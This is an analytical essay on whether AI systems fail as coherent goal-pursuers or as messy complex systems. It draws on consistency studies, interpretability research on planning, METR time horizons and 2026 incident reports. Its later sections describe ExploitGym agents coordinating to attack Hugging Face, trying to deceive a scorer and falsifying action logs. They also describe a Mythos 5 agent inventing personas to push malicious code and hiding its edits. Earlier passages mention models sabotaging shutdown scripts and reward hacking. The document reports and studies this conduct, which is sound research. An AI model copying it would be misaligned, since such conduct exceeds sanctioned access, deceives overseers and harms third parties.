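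Hägele and colleagues accepted some of this criticism. The author who had proposed the name "cross-sample error-consistency" agreed that parts of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper. The revised versions replace "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" or "error incoherence". The blog post now describes an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, and identifies the effect of long tasks as the most robust finding. It also acknowledges that the method needs tasks with a definite right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals. Hägele and colleagues still forecast that failures will look more like industrial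 accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

### Repeated attempts by newer models

Two later studies gave newer models repeated tasks, though neither replicated the experiments of Hägele and colleagues. *MortarBench* (2026) tests agents that process mortgage applications. It uses two sets of documents for each question to check whether a model that fails with one set also fails with the other. The paper reports a risk ratio, which is the chance of an error on the second set after an error on the first, divided by the chance of an error on the second set after a correct answer on the first. If errors were random, the ratio would be 1. It was 3.0 for a Mistral model, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for a Gemini model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors came from false beliefs, not chance.

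A high risk ratio does not show that a model holds false beliefs, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model is wrong at random half the time on a tenth of the questions, and 2% of the time on the rest. Its risk ratio is about 8, although it holds no false beliefs. If answers count only as right or wrong, about 63% of its error is variance. The result shows that errors in this kind of work cluster on particular questions, which helps people decide where to check an agent's work. It doesn't tell us whether the agent would make the same error again.

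Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that even a perfectly coherent agent can give different answers on repeated attempts if the question is ambiguous or the agent doesn't care about the answer. They cite an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. Other researchers found that this apparent self-preservation largely disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown was more important than the work. Graham and colleagues also mention a study that added a neutral option to questions about which nation's citizens to save. GPT-4o chose the neutral option every time, so some of the preferences in earlier experiments may have been nearly random choices.

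They therefore wrote 175 short questions with either serious consequences or an obvious best answer. In one, a user who has had four beers asks whether it is fine to drive home. In another, the model has found a way to copy itself to servers outside its developers' control and must say what it would do. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Saying "it depends" all 20 times counted as one position. They measured the spread with entropy,

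H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. The quantity e^H can be read as an effective number of positions. It is 1 if all the answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. If 19 answers agree and one contradicts them, it is about 1.2.

Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Graham and colleagues also re-examined the raw data of Hägele and colleagues and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend with model size. The models in the table illustrate how this can happen. By entropy, the third model holds about 1.4 positions and the second about 3.8, so the third model is steadier as well as more accurate, but error-incoherence ranks them the other way around.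 Conventional measures capture how much a model varies, while error-incoherence describes what its remaining errors are like.

Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores don't prove these models are coherent. They chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, and developers train models to answer many such questions in one particular way. A sample of 20 answers would also probably miss rare behavior. If a model gave an alarming answer 1% of the time, about 82% of such samples would not include one.

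The same test gave very different results for models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 effective positions, and when asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that expressed desires to harm humans after the same kind of training. Another version of GPT-4.1 had learned harmless-looking facts that together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. It often claimed to be Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?", so it seems to have learned to mention Hitler in many contexts more than to play him as a character.

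This complicates the persona account, which holds that such training selects a different character. The training affected behavior well beyond its narrow subject, but it produced a mixture of characters and habits, and the original assistant still appeared often. Some of the inconsistency may be due to damage, because the version trained on insecure code also lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics, though the Hitler version lost none. Two other models, which had been given a political slant, returned to normal consistency when the researchers mixed ordinary examples into their training. The researchers ran only a few such trials, but the results suggest that a model trained on one narrow fault doesn't reliably show how a coherent AI with a bad goal would behave.

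One model had learned to score well on tasks by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. When asked whether it had goals its developers did not intend, it once answered that it wanted to control any system it was part of. On another attempt, it denied having hidden goals, then described a secret protocol that made it put user engagement ahead of accuracy. Graham and colleagues could not tell whether the second answer was an excuse or active deception. They had only the model's answers, and wrote that they could only speculate without examining the network itself.

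## What studies of network internals find: planning, heuristics or both

Researchers with access to a network's internals can record the activity inside it, alter that activity and see what the network does differently, so they don't have to rely on its answers. They have found planning in some networks, rules of thumb in others, and sometimes both in the same network.

### How to test for a plan

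While a network processes an input, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. To look for a plan, researchers usually start with a probe, a simple program trained on these activations. It learns to predict something about the future, such as where a chess piece will land two turns from now. Researchers also train a probe on activations from a copy of the network with random weights. If that probe does much worse, the first probe must be using information that comes from what the network has learned.

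A successful probe shows that a network contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos doesn't require planning.

Researchers therefore also change the activations. In activation patching, they run the network on two similar inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. In steering, they add a pattern of numbers linked to a particular concept. If the activations contain a plan that the network uses, changing that plan should change the network's behavior to match.

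### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally searches through many possible continuations before it moves, but its network can also pick a strong move without this search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) turned the search off to test whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself or only recognized promising patterns. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In many of them, the right move is a sacrifice that makes sense only because of what follows. For example, White might give up a knight because Black has to take it and White can then give checkmate with a rook.

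The network keeps separate activations for each square, so the researchers could measure how much each square mattered. They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding a pawn, and copied activations from the altered position into the original one, a square at a time. The square where White's rook would land on the following turn was unusually important. If the network had given the right move a 50% chance, copying that square's activations in one of the middle layers would typically have reduced it to 13%, while copying those of the most influential unrelated square would have reduced it only to about 37%. A probe identified the rook's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

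Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which look-ahead was likely, and they didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network does compare several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. But how it looks ahead varies a great deal with the position.

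The chess network Leela does not always play the move its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have chosen had it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer, but the last layers replaced it, usually with a quiet, safe one. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, since a probe could still read the winning continuation and disrupting the look-ahead made the winning move less likely. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats made it find the winning move in 71.7% of a separate set of 8,648 such puzzles. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change solved 519 more and spoiled 129.

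Training would not have rewarded this caution in these positions. The network learns to imitate the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, an average of 93% of it went to the winning move. Such positions probably never came up in training, and the network applied a preference for safety that works well in most games.

Someone who knew only about Leela's look-ahead would therefore have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions. They would have predicted the result of the game more reliably, because a player who misses some brilliant sacrifices out of caution is still trying to win, and Leela still beats nearly everyone.

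### Planning made of simple rules

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator for trying out moves. They count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

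Researchers trained probes on the activations of a network that plays a box-pushing game. For each square, the probes predicted whether the player would later step onto it and whether a box would leave it, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network began with an obvious route and then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate over those steps.

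The researchers then tried to change the network's plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short one. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for a turn in the correct direction at the start of the long one. As a comparison, they added patterns from untrained probes. The table shows the share of levels the network then solved by the long route.

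| Layer altered | Player's path | Player's path, untrained probe | Box's route | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for untrained probes varied widely, but trained probes did better in every layer. This is good evidence that the network acts on the routes the probes detect.

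Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design makes its plans. It stores them in channels, grids with one number for each square of the maze. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The network starts by marking a few squares next to the boxes and the targets. Then it repeatedly applies small rules that extend each path by one square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Paths generally continue straight and turn when they can't. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same rules pass back along the path, so the last few steps of a blocked path disappear and another path can replace them. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

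None of these rules is a plan by itself. One of them amounts to "if a box is going right from this square, it will go right from the next one too". But by applying them repeatedly from both ends of a path, the network carries out a search that a computer scientist would recognize. Erasing what the network had stored in its 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles it solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. When the researchers made the extension rules 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 maze, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 mazes. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, but they found similar channels and rules in four other separately trained networks.

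The Sokoban network therefore fits both models. Its rules are a collection of heuristics, but across the whole maze the network pursues a target and finds another way when the first is blocked. This is evidence against the view that a system made of heuristics will behave incoherently.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one word at a time, often chooses a rhyme before it starts the line. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break before this continuation, the researchers found active features (patterns of activations that correspond to a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. When they activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break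 in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they looked at, perhaps because their tools missed some.

Hanna and Ameisen use this experiment to define planning in a language model. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). *What's the plan?* (2026) also requires evidence of both kinds.

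One test of planning uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". A model can't choose "an" reliably unless it has already selected a word that begins with a vowel. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of several sizes. The smallest always wrote "a", and only those with at least 14 billion parameters regularly got "an" right. When the researchers removed the features for "accountant" from models that had succeeded, "an" became less likely. When they strengthened those features in models with 4 or 8 billion parameters that had failed, "an" became much more likely. The smaller models apparently had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

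Most of the open models did not plan a whole line as Claude had. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time but rarely chose the earlier words in the line to fit the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes. Their probes could detect the coming rhyme in the activations at the line break, more clearly in larger models, but only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 relied on that information. Planning in language models seems to increase with size, at least over short distances, but probes alone would have overstated it because they also detect information a model doesn't use.

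### Sums and orbits without the general rule

Other skills rely on many partial rules, even though they look like a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They classified neurons by the rule each one seemed to follow. One neuron might make answers within a certain range more likely, while another does the same for answers with particular digits.

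Anthropic's researchers found much the same when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the answer was near 92. Another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. An observer who believed this account would have predicted the correct answer but misunderstood how the model reached it.

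Good predictions can also hide the lack of a general rule. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict them very well. According to Newton's law of gravity, the force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had learned this law, a little extra training should have taught it to report the force on a planet. The researchers gave it that training and then searched for the formula that best matched its answers. The formula made no physical sense.

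The model may still have learned something orderly. Kepler described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and an astronomer who knew only Kepler's laws would also have had trouble with questions about force. But the experiment shows that success at one task is a poor guide to what a system will do on a closely related one. A goal might fail to carry over in the same way. A model that reliably imitates people pursuing a goal may have learned what they usually do next without acquiring the goal.

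The Sokoban network's rules worked in a much larger maze with one adjustment, but the orbit model's skill did not carry over to a different question about the same planets. The maze rules probably did better because they work the same way on every square, and because training rewarded the network for finishing whole puzzles, while the orbit model only had to predict a planet's path. Whether a set of heuristics amounts to pursuing a goal therefore seems to depend on how general the rules are and whether training required them to work together.

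### A small shared workspace

Each of these studies examines a single skill. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) examines how a model's processing is organized as a whole. It draws on a theory of the brain in which many specialized processes run in parallel, outside awareness, and a few of their results at a time enter a shared workspace that the other processes can use.

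To find something similar in a language model, they looked for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations in layer ℓ at position t in the text, and h(final, t′) is the list in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h(ℓ, t) affects h(final, t′), and E averages this over positions and a thousand pieces of text. Multiplying a model's activations by J_ℓ gives a ranked list of words that those activations generally make more likely. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the word list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply.

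Only a few of these words are strongly active at a time, and most of the model's features lie outside the workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently and understood what it read but struggled with more complex reasoning.

This finding gives some support to both models. Most of the processing is automatic and doesn't go through any center, as we would expect of a complex system. But there is also a workspace where one concept can influence many processes at once, and a coherent optimizer would probably need something like it. A workspace isn't a goal, though, because the processes that coordinate through it may serve different goals at different times.

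Another limit is that the method mainly detects concepts the model can express in a single word or part of one, so it could miss a goal such as keeping the customer happy. Its results are also hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Goals that come from the instructions

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked directly for goals inside a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They gave it programming steps to carry out in order, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They counted an internal state as a goal only if it appeared before the model began the step, allowed different ways of carrying it out, and lasted until the step was finished.

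The researchers identified 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position, whose combined output represented the next step in the program. When they took this output from three tokens before the code for that step began and fed it into a separate run of the model, the model described the step in English over 90% of the time. When they inserted the output into an unfinished program in another language, C++, the model wrote C++ code for the same step in up to 96% of cases. Another language model judged these results and gave credit for partial matches, so the figures are somewhat generous.

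The representation persisted while the model wrote the code, though it gradually faded. Its persistence is puzzling because the model processes each token in a fixed number of layers, and passing a signal from one token to a later one uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with the code so far and writes what is missing, rather than carrying the goal forward. In support of this, when they changed what the 122 heads read from the instructions midway through a step, the model switched to a different step.

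A goal that a model rereads can be as steady as one it remembers, as an employee who checks her contract every morning may follow it more faithfully than one who relies on memory. But the goal may change if the instructions drop out of an agent's context window or someone alters its notes. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that models of this size don't reliably keep to a step when an unexpected obstacle gets in the way.

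An experiment with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model that moved around a grid gave a similarly mixed result. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent coped with irrelevant changes to the grid, and its internal states were consistent with pursuing a goal. But objects that looked like goals distracted it, and patching its internal states did not reliably change what it did.

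Even the clearest of these plans applies to only one task. The Sokoban network plans a route because the maze contains targets, and it plans a different route in the next maze. The Qwen model's steps come from a list that a person wrote. A goal that lasted beyond the task would have to be in the weights, which stay the same from one task to the next. Leela's caution is a small example of something that does last, since it affects the network's choices in game after game even though nothing on the board requires it.

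Gurnee and colleagues found lasting tendencies of this kind in a language model. After the model was trained as an assistant, concepts such as empathy and safety appeared in the workspace while it was still reading the user's message. When the researchers wrote the start of a reply that went against the model's preferences, the word "but" appeared in the workspace. They also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even in conversations without interruptions, and removing the new concepts from the workspace undid most of the improvement. These results fit the account by Marks and colleagues, in which training strengthens a character that the model brings to many tasks.

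Some of their evidence fits both a coherent optimizer and a messy complex system. When the researchers tested a model's behavior, its workspace sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when they removed these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously. This would happen if the model were a coherent AI that hid its aims whenever it suspected a test, but also if it were a collection of tendencies and a suspicious setting activated the careful ones. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to find out whether the malicious behavior serves the same end in many unrelated tests, and whether removing one internal representation would stop it in all of them.

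## Agents on long tasks and in real incidents

The plans researchers have found inside neural networks cover only a line of verse or a single maze. Agents now work on their own for hours or days, and records of their work show how long they keep pursuing a goal in practice and what they do when they can't reach it in the permitted way.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something close to task persistence, called the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

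METR pays experts to attempt most of the tasks and records their times. It then gives an agent each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. We can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and k is 1. The agent then succeeds on half of the 16-hour tasks and 80% of the 4-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised would care most about that last figure. METR publishes 80% horizons as well as 50% ones, but to measure a 99% horizon it would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

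GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached more than two hours, and in May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is about eight doublings in three years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a later forum post about METR's updated figures, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models.

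The exact values are less certain than the trend. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by early September 2026 it had added no newer model to its chart. It first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, then at 3 hours and 34 minutes after it enlarged the set of tasks. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. Agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole instead of running tests on it.

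Still, an agent must keep track of its purpose to reach a long time horizon. A typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them out. If small errors inevitably built up until long tasks became impossible, the curve should have begun to flatten, and METR has seen no sign of that. The trend fits the argument, made by people who predict a coherent optimizer, that training on long tasks selects for persistence. It provides little evidence about whether anything persists after the task is over.

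In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, only about a sixth of its error would come from variation between attempts. This suggests that much of what stopped GPT-5 was the same on each attempt. But there were only six attempts per task, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task would succeed on all six about half the time.

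### Drift and meltdowns

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to pressures toward a competing one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns as the text got longer, which is roughly what a text predictor would do if its own recent actions began to outweigh its original instructions.

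In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a small daily fee. Each task was easy, but a run could take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. In some of the failed runs, the model forgot its orders or misread a delivery date, then began doing things unrelated to the business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed, and when the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. The failures did not cluster around the point where the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

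These failures fit the complex-system model. With the same instructions, the same AI model ran a decent business on some attempts and collapsed on others, and the collapses served no purpose. Claudius's invented blazer is the same kind of failure. However, the newer models in the second round of Project Vend ran the shop more successfully, with the help of better tools. Notes and procedures can keep an agent on course, but its steadiness then depends on the software around it as well as on the model.

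### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of summer 2026 involved a different kind of failure. In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another, with its usual safety filters off. Some had enough budget to run for days.

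About 1,200 of these agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into part of its production systems. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the others on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traced it to impossible tasks. In some ExploitGym tasks, the specified flaw doesn't let anyone in. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among these 198.

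Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its code improperly, so they put their effort into fooling this scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily a search for answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they had calculated.

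The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
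| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A coherent optimizer would act much like this in some respects. Wanting to pass the test explains most of the list, and two thirds of the agents wanted infrastructure or credentials, which are resources, one of Bostrom's instrumental goals. An observer who knew that the agents wanted to pass could have predicted that they would look for a way around an impossible task, but could hardly have predicted that they would choose Hugging Face.

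But many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. They hoped to find something interesting and share it. The agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that old records might contain something new, and that it had plenty of budget left to help others. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, though they could have questioned whether it existed. The transcripts fit both a coherent pursuit of a goal based on a false belief and a habit of looking for loopholes that continued after it had stopped being useful.

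### Whose goal were they pursuing?

Wijk and colleagues saw no agents taking what they could from the message board while contributing little, as would be expected if each agent only wanted to pass its own task. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to produce information for the others. In one group of experiments, an agent deliberately brought down the software it was meant to break into, to see whether a modified, easier version would replace it. If that failed, the agent had no way to recover.

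Some of these agents gave up less than it seems. Agents that had seen a calculated code believed that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. One of them, which still had a very large budget, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A second agent promised to take part in an experiment, then asked for a two-hour delay. A third pressed it to keep its word because the result could save hundreds of others. The second agent noted that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness and continuity favored going ahead, and it apparently did.

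That looks more like an agent torn between two motives than one maximizing a single utility function. It fits Pope and Turner's account, in which training leaves an agent with several drives that a situation can activate. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found possible sources of these drives. It trains its models to work with one another through an official tool, but in rare cases agents had learned to improvise their own channels. Training rewarded this behavior, and the more serious cases rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. Training had also rewarded cheating. One agent that had to recreate a software library copied the hidden original into its answer and received full credit.

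The agents were also inconsistent about what they were willing to do. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that the investigators checked for this, agents often acknowledged that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but decided against deleting or restarting the company's machines. A third asked the group for permission to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. A fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the third agent complied, although both were using a computer that agents had already broken into. One agent explained its decision to go on by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

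A scan of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did. These agents tended to decide that reporting was not their task or that they had no one to report to, and they did not look for a way to reach someone.

The agents' deception also bears on the choice between the two models. At least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the aim was to deceive the automated scorer. Agents hardly ever reasoned about avoiding human notice, although a few gave malicious changes harmless-looking descriptions at Hugging Face. They also did not try to disguise their written reasoning, which set out the whole scheme. An AI with a hidden long-term goal would have worried more about its developers than about a scorer, but these agents used deception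 to pursue a goal that ended with the test.

### Seven hundred copies

Sohl-Dickstein thought that varied failures would be harder to coordinate across copies than consistent ones. In July, copies of two models coordinated within days, without any person planning it. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined the attack.

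One agent with a large budget took over the notes of another whose budget was running out, then divided the work among hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents worked out conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing jobs. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Together they reached results that the investigators think a single long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached.

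The coordination was often poor as well. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Agents announced patterns in when their environments would reset, prepared for the predicted moment, and were wrong. By July 13 the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer, and the investigators could not tell how much of the collaboration had helped and how much had been a distraction. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped abruptly for unknown reasons, so we don't know what they would have submitted.

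The high rate of participation is weaker evidence of a shared goal than it may seem, because these agents were copies of nearly the same network, faced the same kind of impossible task and were reading each other's messages. Their agreement could have come from a common goal, or from common habits and one persuasive agent. The group still comes closer than any other case in AI so far to having an emergent goal, since it kept recruiting and researching in directions that no person had chosen and that many members could not benefit from.

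The source of the copies' agreement may not matter much for safety. Copies that share a training history will share habits, and a message board was enough for them to turn those habits into a joint campaign. Copies that can communicate may not behave like a thousand agents with a thousand passing aims, who would have trouble cooperating.

### The same model on other days

Later in July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access open. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions in 10 of the runs that went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

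Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The agent was trying to solve the challenge, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

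| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Comparing runs would make Mythos 5 look inconsistent, because it stayed within bounds in about four out of five. But within the worst run it pursued one goal for a long time, tried new methods after setbacks and hid what it had done. It resembles the hypothetical payments agent that steals in one run out of ten.

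Neither model predicted this combination well. An agent with one steady goal that justified deceiving strangers should have deceived them whenever the same situation arose, while an agent made of loosely connected habits should have drifted to something else before it had built a set of false identities. The evidence better fits a mixed picture in which chance and circumstances determine which approach an agent adopts, and training on long tasks makes it persist with that approach.

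The setup differed between runs, though. AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going outside the task. This explains only part of the difference between runs, since in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with directions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

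At the rate AISI found, five test runs of Mythos 5 would have had about a 30% chance of showing nothing wrong. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, the chance would have been about 87%.

OpenAI's agents became more likely to misbehave the longer they worked. They rarely gave up on a task, and OpenAI found that the share taking part in the message board could rise with the amount of reasoning it allowed them. Hägele and colleagues found that errors on test questions varied more in longer attempts, but here longer attempts led many agents to the same few kinds of cheating. The tasks may explain the difference, since a chemistry question has many wrong answers, while an agent with plenty of time on an impossible task has a limited number of ways to appear to succeed.

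### Reading motives from transcripts

Everything above about what the agents wanted comes from text they wrote while working. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied mostly on AI analysts running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were describing. One played down a plainly deceptive act, and a second suggested that even this description might be too alarming, because the other agents on the board had approved the act. The investigators did not have time to check the table of 100 motives in detail, and they couldn't rule out that the analysts had misled them on purpose, though they saw no case of it.

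A model's stated reasons can also be wrong without being deceptive. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did an addition described carrying the one, but it had not done so. Actions are better evidence than stated reasons. The agents did spend their time on the scorer and give up budget for one another, whatever their reasons were.

AISI also could not establish when its agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of a game, it was pursuing the game's goal by means that games allow. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed.

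Incidents also come to light because something went wrong. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were probably no more than a few percent of the total. The figure of over 90% applies only to agents that had found the board and stayed there, and the report includes very little about the rest. OpenAI also chose conditions that its customers don't face, including tasks nobody could complete and budgets far beyond those of its products.

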